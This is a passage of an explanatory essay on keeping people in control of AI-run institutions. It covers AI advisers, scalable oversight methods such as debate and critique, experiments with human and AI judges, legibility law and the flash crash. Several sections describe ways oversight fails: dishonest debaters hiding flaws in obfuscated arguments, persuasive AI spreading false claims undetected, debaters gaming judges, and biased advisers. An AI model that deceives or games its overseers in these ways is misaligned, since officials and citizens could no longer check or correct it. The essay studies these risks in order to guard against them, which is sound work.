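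An honest adviser should also say what its model leaves out. The model assumes that the agents will keep responding as they have in the past. If the bank retrained its agent and the credit response rose to 0.5, the two responses would add to 1 and each round of increases would be as large as the last, so rents would keep climbing until something outside the model stopped them. The model also contains no individual households, so the adviser can't use it to tell the mayor which poor tenants would lose out if benefits rose more slowly.

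Simplifying gets harder as the city automates. Three agents form three pairs that might affect each other, while a thousand agents form 499,500. The adviser can use more computing power to study them, but the mayor can't read a longer page every year. More and more of the judgement about what matters will therefore happen before she sees anything. An adviser could keep her informed at this scale only by picking the few interactions that matter, and she may not be able to tell when it has picked the wrong ones. (Researchers have run experiments on whether people can check advice of this kind.)

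### Advisers in government

Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users of its forecasting, scenario and public-source tools at first, because getting the most out of them may take a lot of time and computing power. The public would benefit indirectly, as they do from weather satellites without looking at the data. Adoption would also need somebody inside a ministry willing to risk their reputation on the tool.

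Forethought names no government that relies on such an adviser and offers no evaluation of the results, so its case for them is that they seem feasible and useful. To test whether an adviser improves officials' understanding, a city could give one to half of its housing officials, ask everyone to predict how rents would respond to several policy changes, and then ask again with the adviser switched off. Hours saved and user satisfaction wouldn't measure this. If officials did well only with the adviser on, their ability to correct the housing system would depend on the adviser being right. Those who still did well without it would have learned something and could notice when it was wrong.

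### Whether honest advisers would be enough

Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues think that good advisers would largely solve the problem. If a governance structure were about to take power away from people, the reasoning goes, they could ask an AI system what would happen and then choose something else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes this position in a post of quick guesses that he wrote in about an hour and a half. In it, Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, claims that the problem would be "mostly resolved" if people had AI representatives that helped them use the power they have now. (The intelligence curse is the idea that most people will lose power once their work has no economic value.)

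Greenblatt's AI representatives would advise people and act for them. They could invest a person's savings as skilfully as anyone else's, and warn that person when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. This would be enough only if developers could make AI that was honest and loyal to its user, people asked it the right questions and acted on the answers, and institutions let them do so.

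An AI adviser's honesty depends partly on technical work and partly on who controls the adviser. Greenblatt wants regulation or a norm requiring AI companies to let others fine-tune their models, which means training them further to change how they behave. Other firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. He compares this to Chromium, the shared software on which several companies build their own web browsers. Outside inspectors would check that the access was real, or independent firms would host the models. The AI companies could still block uses such as making bioweapons but would otherwise have little say over what customers did.

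Commenters on Greenblatt's post doubted that this would work. One pointed out that AI companies' power comes from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that access to fine-tuning fixes neither. Another replied that competition among the firms offering fine-tuned versions could drive prices down. A further objection was that a government could reasonably insist that every adviser put obeying its laws first, and could then rewrite the laws. Such an adviser might explain the housing benefit formula honestly but refuse to help tenants organise a rent strike because the council had banned rent strikes the week before. Tenants couldn't rely on it in a dispute with the council, even though it would never lie to them.

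Outsiders could test for some kinds of disloyalty. Forethought suggests "flip tests", which present an AI system with the same scenario twice, changing only which organisation or ideology is on which side. Such a test would show if an adviser judged a rent increase more favourably when its own developer was the landlord. A bias that appeared only in rare and important cases would be much harder to find.

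Defenders of the argument expect people to ask out of self-interest. Shareholders and ministers don't want to lose their power, so it would be odd if they never asked an AI system whether they were about to. This is plausible for people who already know they have something to lose, but less so for everybody else. Forethought itself expects that most people won't care enough to seek out such tools unless they are built into products they already use. People may also ask questions that are too narrow. A housing official with a backlog will ask how to process claims faster, and can get excellent answers for years without ever asking whether the benefit formula is pushing up rents.

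People don't always deal with a danger they know about. Governments have had detailed scientific assessments of climate change for decades, but they have still done far less than those assessments show is needed. Often this is because the people who could act would bear the burden while others got most of the benefit. An honest adviser could tell every landlord in the city that the feedback is driving up rents, and many of them would welcome it because they would earn more.

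*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment, unlike a sudden takeover, would unfold slowly enough for people to understand it better as it started and to use powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. This is a good reason to expect people to notice, but the losses may be very uneven. As Clarke suggested, many institutions may also be unable to function without the systems responsible by the time the losses are obvious.

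The hardest objection to answer seems to be that institutions will have advisers too. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, asks what happens when states and corporations get representatives much more capable than an ordinary person's. A large company can already hire better lawyers than someone who sues it, but the lawyers on both sides have human brains, so the individual sometimes outwits the company. If she has a cheap AI model and the company has the best one available, running on as much computing power as it can use, Kulveit would expect her to lose. Even if the company's representatives were no more capable than hers, it could have thousands of them sharing information and working towards one goal, while hers would have to reach agreements with the representatives of people who want different things.

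Kulveit admits that this isn't certain, because nobody has a good theory of how differences in ability affect the deals AI systems reach. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of funding. Some replies to his post were more hopeful. One argued that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies wouldn't be the only ones with this advantage. In the city, this would help tenants when they all want lower rents, but less when recipients of housing benefit want it raised and the other tenants want it cut.

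Another commenter proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative, and that these representatives debate under fixed rules in a kind of parliament. This would address unequal access, but the government would then operate everybody's adviser, which again raises the worry about whose rules the adviser follows. A third commenter pointed out that equal advisers might not keep people equal, because those who start with more capital can use strategies that others can't afford. Suppose small savers earn 5% a year and the very rich earn 7% from investments that require a large stake. Even with equally good advice, a small saver's wealth would fall by 43% relative to a rich person's over thirty years.

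In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes a "shell game" in which the hard part of a problem always turns out to be in some part of the system other than the one under discussion. He calls this a subjective account of his own conversations. The argument for advisers can easily take this form. Advisers will protect citizens if the state makes sure everyone has a good one, the state will do this if voters insist, and voters will know to insist because their advisers will tell them.

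Defenders can answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that people don't need advisers to start. They already have votes, savings and jobs that matter, and Greenblatt wants them to use this power, while they still have it, to demand loyal advisers. His argument therefore depends on timing, and he isn't sure that good advisers will arrive before people have lost much of their influence. One critic argues that they will arrive too late, because large organisations will use AI better than ordinary people until it is good enough that the user's own skill doesn't matter, and by then ordinary people will have nothing left to bargain with. Someone else replied that the powerful are not a single group, and that some of them would want to protect a system of public advisers from the others.

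The critic also seems to overlook that mediocre advice helps most when people have no other advice. A tenant who has never spoken to a lawyer may gain more from a fairly good AI adviser than a company with fifty lawyers gains from an excellent one. So advisers could narrow the gap for a time, though nobody knows how long. Kulveit, too, thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but he concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. In the invented city, an adviser could tell every tenant how to reform the benefit formula, but only the council could change it. And if the bank preferred to keep its records private, the adviser couldn't have worked out the reform unless some rule made the bank open them.

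## Checking an adviser who knows more than you do

Even if the bank opened its records, the mayor would still have to decide whether to believe her adviser. She asked it about rents because she couldn't work out the answer herself, so she can't check its answer that way. She could look at the adviser's track record, but that may consist mostly of easier questions. The next rent shock will show whether the advice was right, but the council will have acted on it by then.

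People have long had to rely on doctors and lawyers who know more than they do, and they often check the advice by getting a second opinion. Scalable oversight is a similar approach for AI, a set of methods that use AI to help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger system's work. Researchers developed most of these methods for training AI models, where the judge's verdict determines what a model learns, but a mayor could also use them to question advice.

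### Debate, consultancy and critique

In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. Experimenters usually choose the consultant's side at random, so about half of consultants defend a false answer. In open consultancy, the AI system defends its own answer, which is much closer to what a real adviser does.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. Suppose one adviser tells the mayor that a smaller benefit response would keep the next rent rise below 3%, and another is assigned to argue that it wouldn't. Each makes its case, reads the other's, and replies for a fixed number of rounds. The mayor can question both and picks a winner at the end.

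A person judging a debate between two AIs doesn't need to follow everything, because the debaters should narrow the dispute to something small. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that relies on a software library, the coder points to the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. A person can look up the version and settle the debate without reading the program. If an argument has a million steps and each round halves the part in dispute, the debaters reach a single step after 20 rounds.

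Critique is a shorter format. One AI system gives an answer, another writes a criticism of it, and the judge reads both. The first system does not reply to the criticism, and in some versions the critic may decide that the answer is right.

Debate relies on the assumption that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent with the evidence, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which measured AI models' opinions on subjective questions before having them debate, provides some early support for this. It leaves open whether the pattern will hold in much more capable systems. The truth can also be at a disadvantage when it is complicated. For example, a tired judge may prefer "Greedy landlords raised the rents" to the correct explanation,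 which involves two automated systems responding to each other.

Debate can also lead a judge to the right verdict without much understanding. The mayor might correctly pick the winner because of a single entry in a lending record, yet be unable to explain the housing market. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research, hoped that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, the process would lead back to a situation in which a person fully understood why the answer was correct. Most experiments, however, measure only whether the judge chose correctly.

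### Arguments too long to search

Narrowing works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest adviser supports a false conclusion with 1,000 separate claims, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but if it can't tell which claim is wrong, it has to guess. The judge checks the claim the opponent picks and finds nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000. An honest argument would pass the same check every time, so the judge can hardly tell the two arguments apart.

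Prime numbers provide a cleaner example. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing any of its divisors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, split the possible divisors into ranges, and assert that no range contains an actual divisor. The honest debater knows that this is false for at least one range, but it can't say which without finding a divisor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for suitably chosen numbers. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it could use this tactic without knowing anything its opponent doesn't.

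Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer. A prover breaks its argument into claims, and an estimator gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It breaks that claim down in the same way, and the process repeats until a person judges the last claim directly. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more when the error is large.

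Suppose a false argument contains ten claims, one of them is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give every claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, and if the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, compete successfully against a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power, and that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable.

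An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't easily overturn the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The drug would keep its majority unless at least a quarter of those favourable studies were wrong. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, it would lose its majority at most 20% of the time. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has no such margin. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, in the worst case there is always a wrong step.

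The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it provides no way to tell them from false ones. In the invented city, the advice that a reform would keep the next rise below 3% was still correct when the estimate of the credit response was off by 0.05, but the forecast of a 10% rise without the reform was not. The mayor could therefore expect this kind of debate to help more with the reform than with the forecast.

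This result is about idealised players. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The computing power that the proof allows the estimator grows roughly eightfold with each claim added to a step, so each step can split an argument into only a few parts. The prover must also be able to answer every claim in its own argument, which may be hard for an adviser on the causes of a housing shortage.

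### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports, in its review of past work, that short debates failed to help people answer reading-comprehension questions in 2022, but that debate beat consultancy a year later when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges instead of people. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

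People often already have an opinion about what an adviser is explaining. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. They answered, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with the AI model GPT-4o, and answered again. A session took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

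Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, leaving debate 10 percentage points ahead. The lead was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped largely by protecting people from bad advice. Among people who started with the correct answer and heard a consultant argue against it, about half gave it up. After consultancy, people's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing from a single consultant, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "50%".

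The comparison is unfair to consultancy, however, because the consultant was wrong about half the time, and nobody would keep such an adviser. The paper's breakdown of the results allows a rough correction. People reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended it, and in about 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would be right about 70% of the time, the same as with debate. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time, though they would reach 90% if they simply followed its advice. People would probably trust a better adviser more, so these figures are only indicative, but they suggest that debate helps most when advisers are bad.

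Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested the more realistic situation in which the adviser is usually right. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to look into, which the researchers hoped would help them catch its mistakes.

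GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%, so neither group's research did better than accepting every answer without checking. The list may have failed partly because GPT-4's suggestions were poor. When its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

The most worrying finding seems to be that people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many participants took finding no contradiction as confirmation. One explained that nothing they had read disputed the AI's answer, so "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". An official who looks for evidence against an adviser's theory of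 rents, and finds none because she doesn't know where to look, could easily make the same mistake.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with an AI model did better than either alone. On the factual questions, people were more often right when they had talked to the model less. This is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and leaving the rest to the AI. Suppose a person knows 30 answers out of 100 and the AI is right 75% of the time. Together they get 30 plus three quarters of the other 70, or about 83. The person alone, guessing between two options on the other 70, would get 65. The team does better than either member even though the person never checks the AI's answers. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the team gets 75, the same as the AI alone.

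These results come from simple methods, laypeople and an AI model from 2023. The experiment did not include a full debate, and experts might have done better. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a scalable oversight method had done better than with open consultancy with a leading AI model. Anyone who proposes debate as a safeguard for ministers should have to show that it works better than letting ministers accept the adviser's answer.

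### Judges also need ability

Another format can work better than open consultancy when the judge is an AI model. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested one in which a strong model proposed solutions to coding, logic and mathematics problems. Another copy of the strong model chose whether to agree and wrote a critique, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. This format improved on consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. On logic puzzles it raised judges' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions.

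The weakest judges gained little or nothing. They tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it, and when they did test it, they made basic arithmetic mistakes. Even the judges that improved relied heavily on the critic. In one pairing, the judge scored 0.88 on a measure of correct classification when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging was rubber-stamping.

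Judges who saw only the solution and one critique did about as well as those who read the whole exchange, so the replies added almost nothing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a paper on such experiments, therefore recommends the shorter format of answer, critique and judgement. Before relying on a critic, it also proposes checking whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. A city could test both by giving its own officials critiques of advice whose faults it already knows.

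Julian Michael, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected in the comments that this was not really debate, since the critic was free to agree. He thought it was more like giving a grader extra help, and wanted to see tests where the two sides have opposing interests. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and plan to test adversarial debate too. The distinction matters much more to a mayor if one of her advisers works for the bank than if they are all honest.

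Weak judges may need an alternative to debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports experiments in which two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step and presented the judge with what they had agreed. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average but lowered that of stronger judges by about 3%, perhaps because stronger judges could learn from the conflict itself. If ordinary people are like the weakest judges, they might follow a joint account more easily than a debate between experts. But they would also lose their protection if both systems agreed on something false.

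This leaves open what happens as the advisers get further ahead. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points out of eleven. They had AI models of different abilities judge debates. On most of the question sets, better models made better judges. Better debaters were no more successful than weaker ones, as one might expect when both sides improve together.

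They then used the fitted curves to estimate how well a weaker overseer would do against stronger systems, either directly or through a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Success generally fell as the gap grew. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. This is a projection from a simple kind of debate with AI models as judges, so we can't infer much about ministers from the exact figure. But the trend is a particular problem for human judges. If good judgement depends mostly on the judge's own ability, developers can build a better AI judge next year, but they have no similar way to improve a human judge.

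### When clear explanations are also persuasive ones

A good adviser answers quickly, has plenty of relevant facts, and adapts its explanation to the listener. These skills also help it persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again.

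Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters picked the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Many came back for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

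The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

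Listeners could barely tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling they had learned a lot as true claims were. So a ministry can't find out whether an adviser is informing people by asking them whether they feel informed.

Limiting an adviser's answers to, say, 50 words at a time would make it harder for the adviser to mislead a mayor, but she would also learn less from it. When the AI had to write like a person, people's ratings of how much they learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that learning may have been illusory, but presumably not all of it.

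When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an adviser that an official consults every day or a council vote held the next morning.

The experiments also had only one persuader per conversation, so they resemble consultancy. In a debate, an equally fluent opponent could point out false claims, and fluency would at least give neither side an advantage. That is probably the best argument for having two advisers. But if listeners can't judge accuracy, whoever makes more claims may win, so a fair debate would need a strict word limit for each side. In one experiment cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, training debaters against a weaker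 AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to game the judge.

### Shared blind spots

One reason to consider letting AI do the checking as well is that human judges are slow and easy to persuade. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged their debates about as accurately as people did, and that its accuracy reached 78.5% when they told it to answer as a person with a particular background and beliefs. AI checkers add less safety the more they make the same mistakes as each other and as the adviser.

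Suppose an adviser's reports contain 1,000 faults, and two AI checkers each miss 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second checker misses 10 of the 100 faults that the first missed, so 1% of all faults get past both. If their mistakes overlap more and the second checker misses 50 of those 100, 5% get past both, even though each checker still misses only 10% on its own.

Adding checkers may not fix this. Suppose some faults are invisible to every checker of this kind, and the checkers' other mistakes are independent. If two checkers together miss 5% of faults, about 4.7% of all faults must be invisible. Ten checkers would then still miss 4.7%, whereas ten fully independent ones would miss almost none.

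There is good evidence that AI models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more. The models in Elasky's experiments always came from the same family, so the critic and judge may have shared blind spots too.

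A test of AI models' knowledge of Colombian law shows how little a vote can help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. (The 87% doesn't tell us how often one model fails when another does, which is what the example of the two checkers turns on.)

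Disagreement among advisers may be more useful than their majority vote. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7%, but in about nine tenths of those cases at least one other model was right. A mayor with several advisers could therefore spend her limited time on the points where they disagree. This would work only if dissent were fairly rare when the majority was right, since otherwise she would have too much to investigate. On the remaining 1.6% of questions, none of the models' answers was correct.

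Catalini and colleagues' pessimism about AI checking depended on how much shared errors would weaken it. These results suggest that shared errors do weaken it, but not by how much for an adviser on housing. The city could reduce the problem by choosing AI checkers from different developers, giving them different data, and having people examine a random sample of what they all approved. The human review matters most, because it is the only one of these measures that could reveal a fault that every AI system misses.

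### From test questions to a city

Apart from the persuasion studies, these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to score the judges. Many of a mayor's questions have no known answer. If the council reforms housing benefit, nobody will ever observe what rents would have been without the reform. A researcher also couldn't look up whether lower rents justify a poor tenant's loss. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their results will carry over to fuzzier tasks, even within scientific research.

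The discouraging results probably carry over to an automated city more easily than the encouraging ones. Recchia's participants failed to catch mistakes about surgery and contract law, which are covered in textbooks, while no textbook explains how three automated systems interact in one particular city. The clearest successes for debate and critique came where a judge could test a program or check a step in a puzzle. The researchers also supplied the question, but a mayor has to decide what to ask. If the mayor asks two advisers whether higher benefits help poor tenants, they might debate it honestly without mentioning the bank.

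However, the experiments also left out some advantages that a mayor has. She can take weeks over a decision instead of 20 minutes, ask a housing economist to judge the debate with her, and try the reform in one district first. She can also check the answers to parts of her question. For example, a critic might object that bank lending also fell in the month when benefit payments were late, which would undermine the adviser's estimate of how strongly benefits affect rents. Her staff can look up whether lending fell. An outside expert could review the statistical judgement needed to turn such facts into an estimate, but choosing a policy also requires a view about whom it should help.

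Critique could help with advice about a whole society when the advice rests on facts that someone can look up, but it would help much less otherwise. To measure how much it helps, a city could take rent shocks from other places that its AI systems have not seen, plant errors in some of an adviser's accounts of them, and ask officials to decide whether each account is right. One group would work with the adviser alone and another with the adviser and a critic. The city would then compare each group's accuracy with the accuracy of accepting everything the adviser wrote. The critic might well help only some officials. If it claims that the bank changed its lending rules in March, an official can check this only if she can open the rules and understand them.

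## Requirements that automated systems be legible

An official who has access to a bank's lending rules may still not understand them. Politicians who call for transparent AI may want organisations to keep records of what their systems do, give reasons for the results, or use only systems simple enough for people to follow. An organisation can do any of these without doing the others.

### Records, reasons and simplicity

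Suppose the city's benefit agent cuts a tenant's housing benefit by €80 a month. If the city keeps good records, an investigator can find out what data the agent used, which version was running and when it made the decision. If the city has to give reasons, it must tell the tenant, for example, that the agent counted her son's wages as household income. If the city may use only simple systems, the benefit formula fits on a page and she can work out the result herself.

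Records make a system auditable, but they don't make it legible. An investigator could replay a large neural network's decision exactly and still have no idea why it counted a tenant's wages. A one-page formula is legible even if the city keeps no records, but without them the tenant can't prove that someone entered the wrong income.

Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 distinguished between auditable and legible agents in their guidance on AI agents. They call an agent auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify what it did, and legible if its developers can present its plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that users and affected outsiders can follow. They also asked organisations to flag important decisions as the agent makes them, because a complete log is of little use to people who don't have time to read it.

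A stated reason can sound right without explaining anything. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, warns of explanations that serve only to win approval. He cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work, people judged better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

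Lumbroso therefore wants every important choice to come with a condition under which it would have gone the other way, stated so that someone else can test it. "Your benefit fell because your household earned more than €2,000 a month" meets this standard because anyone with access to the agent can enter €1,990 and see whether the benefit still falls, whereas "Your benefit reflects your circumstances" gives them nothing to test. A record is scored by how well a second reader can use it to predict what the agent will do in a slightly altered case. This test doesn't require knowing what went on inside the model, which is useful because a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

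His examples come from his own software projects and have no comparison group, so it is still unclear how well the test works. One example, in which AI systems built him a mobile app in a programming language he didn't know, also shows the test's limits. He could check whether the app did what he wanted. He could also read and question the reasons for its internal design, but he would have needed someone else to verify them, much as a mayor would.

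Kulveit and colleagues want a broader standard for law, public institutions and science, requiring that people be able to understand AI systems or their outputs. They worry that if AI drafts and interprets most legislation, the rules will come to suit machines, and citizens will need AI to tell them what the law is. The standard is easier to enforce when it applies to outputs. A ministry could then draft a housing law with a model nobody understands, as long as people could understand the law.

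The proposal doesn't specify how understandable an output must be, or to whom. For a housing law, the ministry could ask a sample of tenants and landlords to apply the draft to ten cases and count how many they get right. In science, the standard might delay a useful result until somebody could follow it. Some researchers are moving in the opposite direction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a proposal to replace the scientific paper with research records made for AI agents, on the grounds that papers leave so much out only because human readers are slow.

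Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests substitutes for cases where nobody can explain a particular decision in plain terms. These include published principles stating what a system is meant to do and what it will not do, short letters about important decisions, and a reliable way to have a decision reconsidered. His concern is whether people accept a system's authority as rightful, and he cites research in which people accepted even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities explained them. But people can accept a system without being able to correct it. For example, every tenant in a city could receive a letter about her rent without anyone working out why rents were rising.

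### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on record-keeping and explanation for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 13 requires their makers to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people harmed by certain decisions based on such a system the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A separate article requires human oversight, but none of these articles requires a system to be simple.

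EU data protection law gives people a right to information about decisions that a machine makes more or less alone. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what this right includes, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

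The ruling comes close to requiring part of practical understanding, because it treats an account of what would have changed a result as a good explanation of that result. It also bars companies from complying in the easiest way, by sending the customer a technical file.

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published the amendment on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

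It is less clear whether the AI Act's right to an explanation has been postponed too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponed duties as the bulk of those in Chapter III, which contains Articles 12 and 13. Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, simply lists December 2027 as the date for the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems. The right to an explanation under data protection law applies in the meantime.

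Sixteen months is a short delay for a law, but automation could grow a lot in that time. If automated output doubled every year, it would be about two and a half times as large by the first new date as on the old one. Organisations would also have built many of their systems by then, and adding records to a system designed without them is usually harder than including them from the start.

### Who holds the evidence

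Even once these duties apply, the organisation that owes an explanation may be unable to give one. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an automated decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software and business rules, often run by different companies. Organisations commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that turned its output into a decision.

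Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage in March because she scored 630 and the bank's software supplier had temporarily raised the pass mark from 620 to 640. The bank's log contains only her income, her debts and the word "refused". When she complains in September, the bank runs her application again and it passes. The bank can guess at a reason, but it can't honestly tell her why it refused her, even if everyone there wants to help.

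The AI Act only partly solves this. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their control. The supplier may hold the rest and treat it as a trade secret. Abiri distinguishes this kind of opacity, where a company withholds information, from opacity caused by the model's complexity. A bank could address the first kind by refusing to buy any system without a full history of its versions and settings. A large bank might get a supplier to agree to this, but a landlord with six flats probably wouldn't, so the law may have to require suppliers to provide the history.

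### The flash crash

Financial markets provide a real example of what happens when evidence is scattered among many organisations. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or roughly 9%. Shares in some large companies briefly traded for a penny, and others for $100,000.

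The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint explanation on 30 September, 147 days later. They found that an investment firm had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began trading them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

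As in the invented city, each program behaved sensibly given its instructions, and the trouble came from how the programs responded to each other. The official explanation was also incomplete. The 2010 report did not mention a trader in London whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

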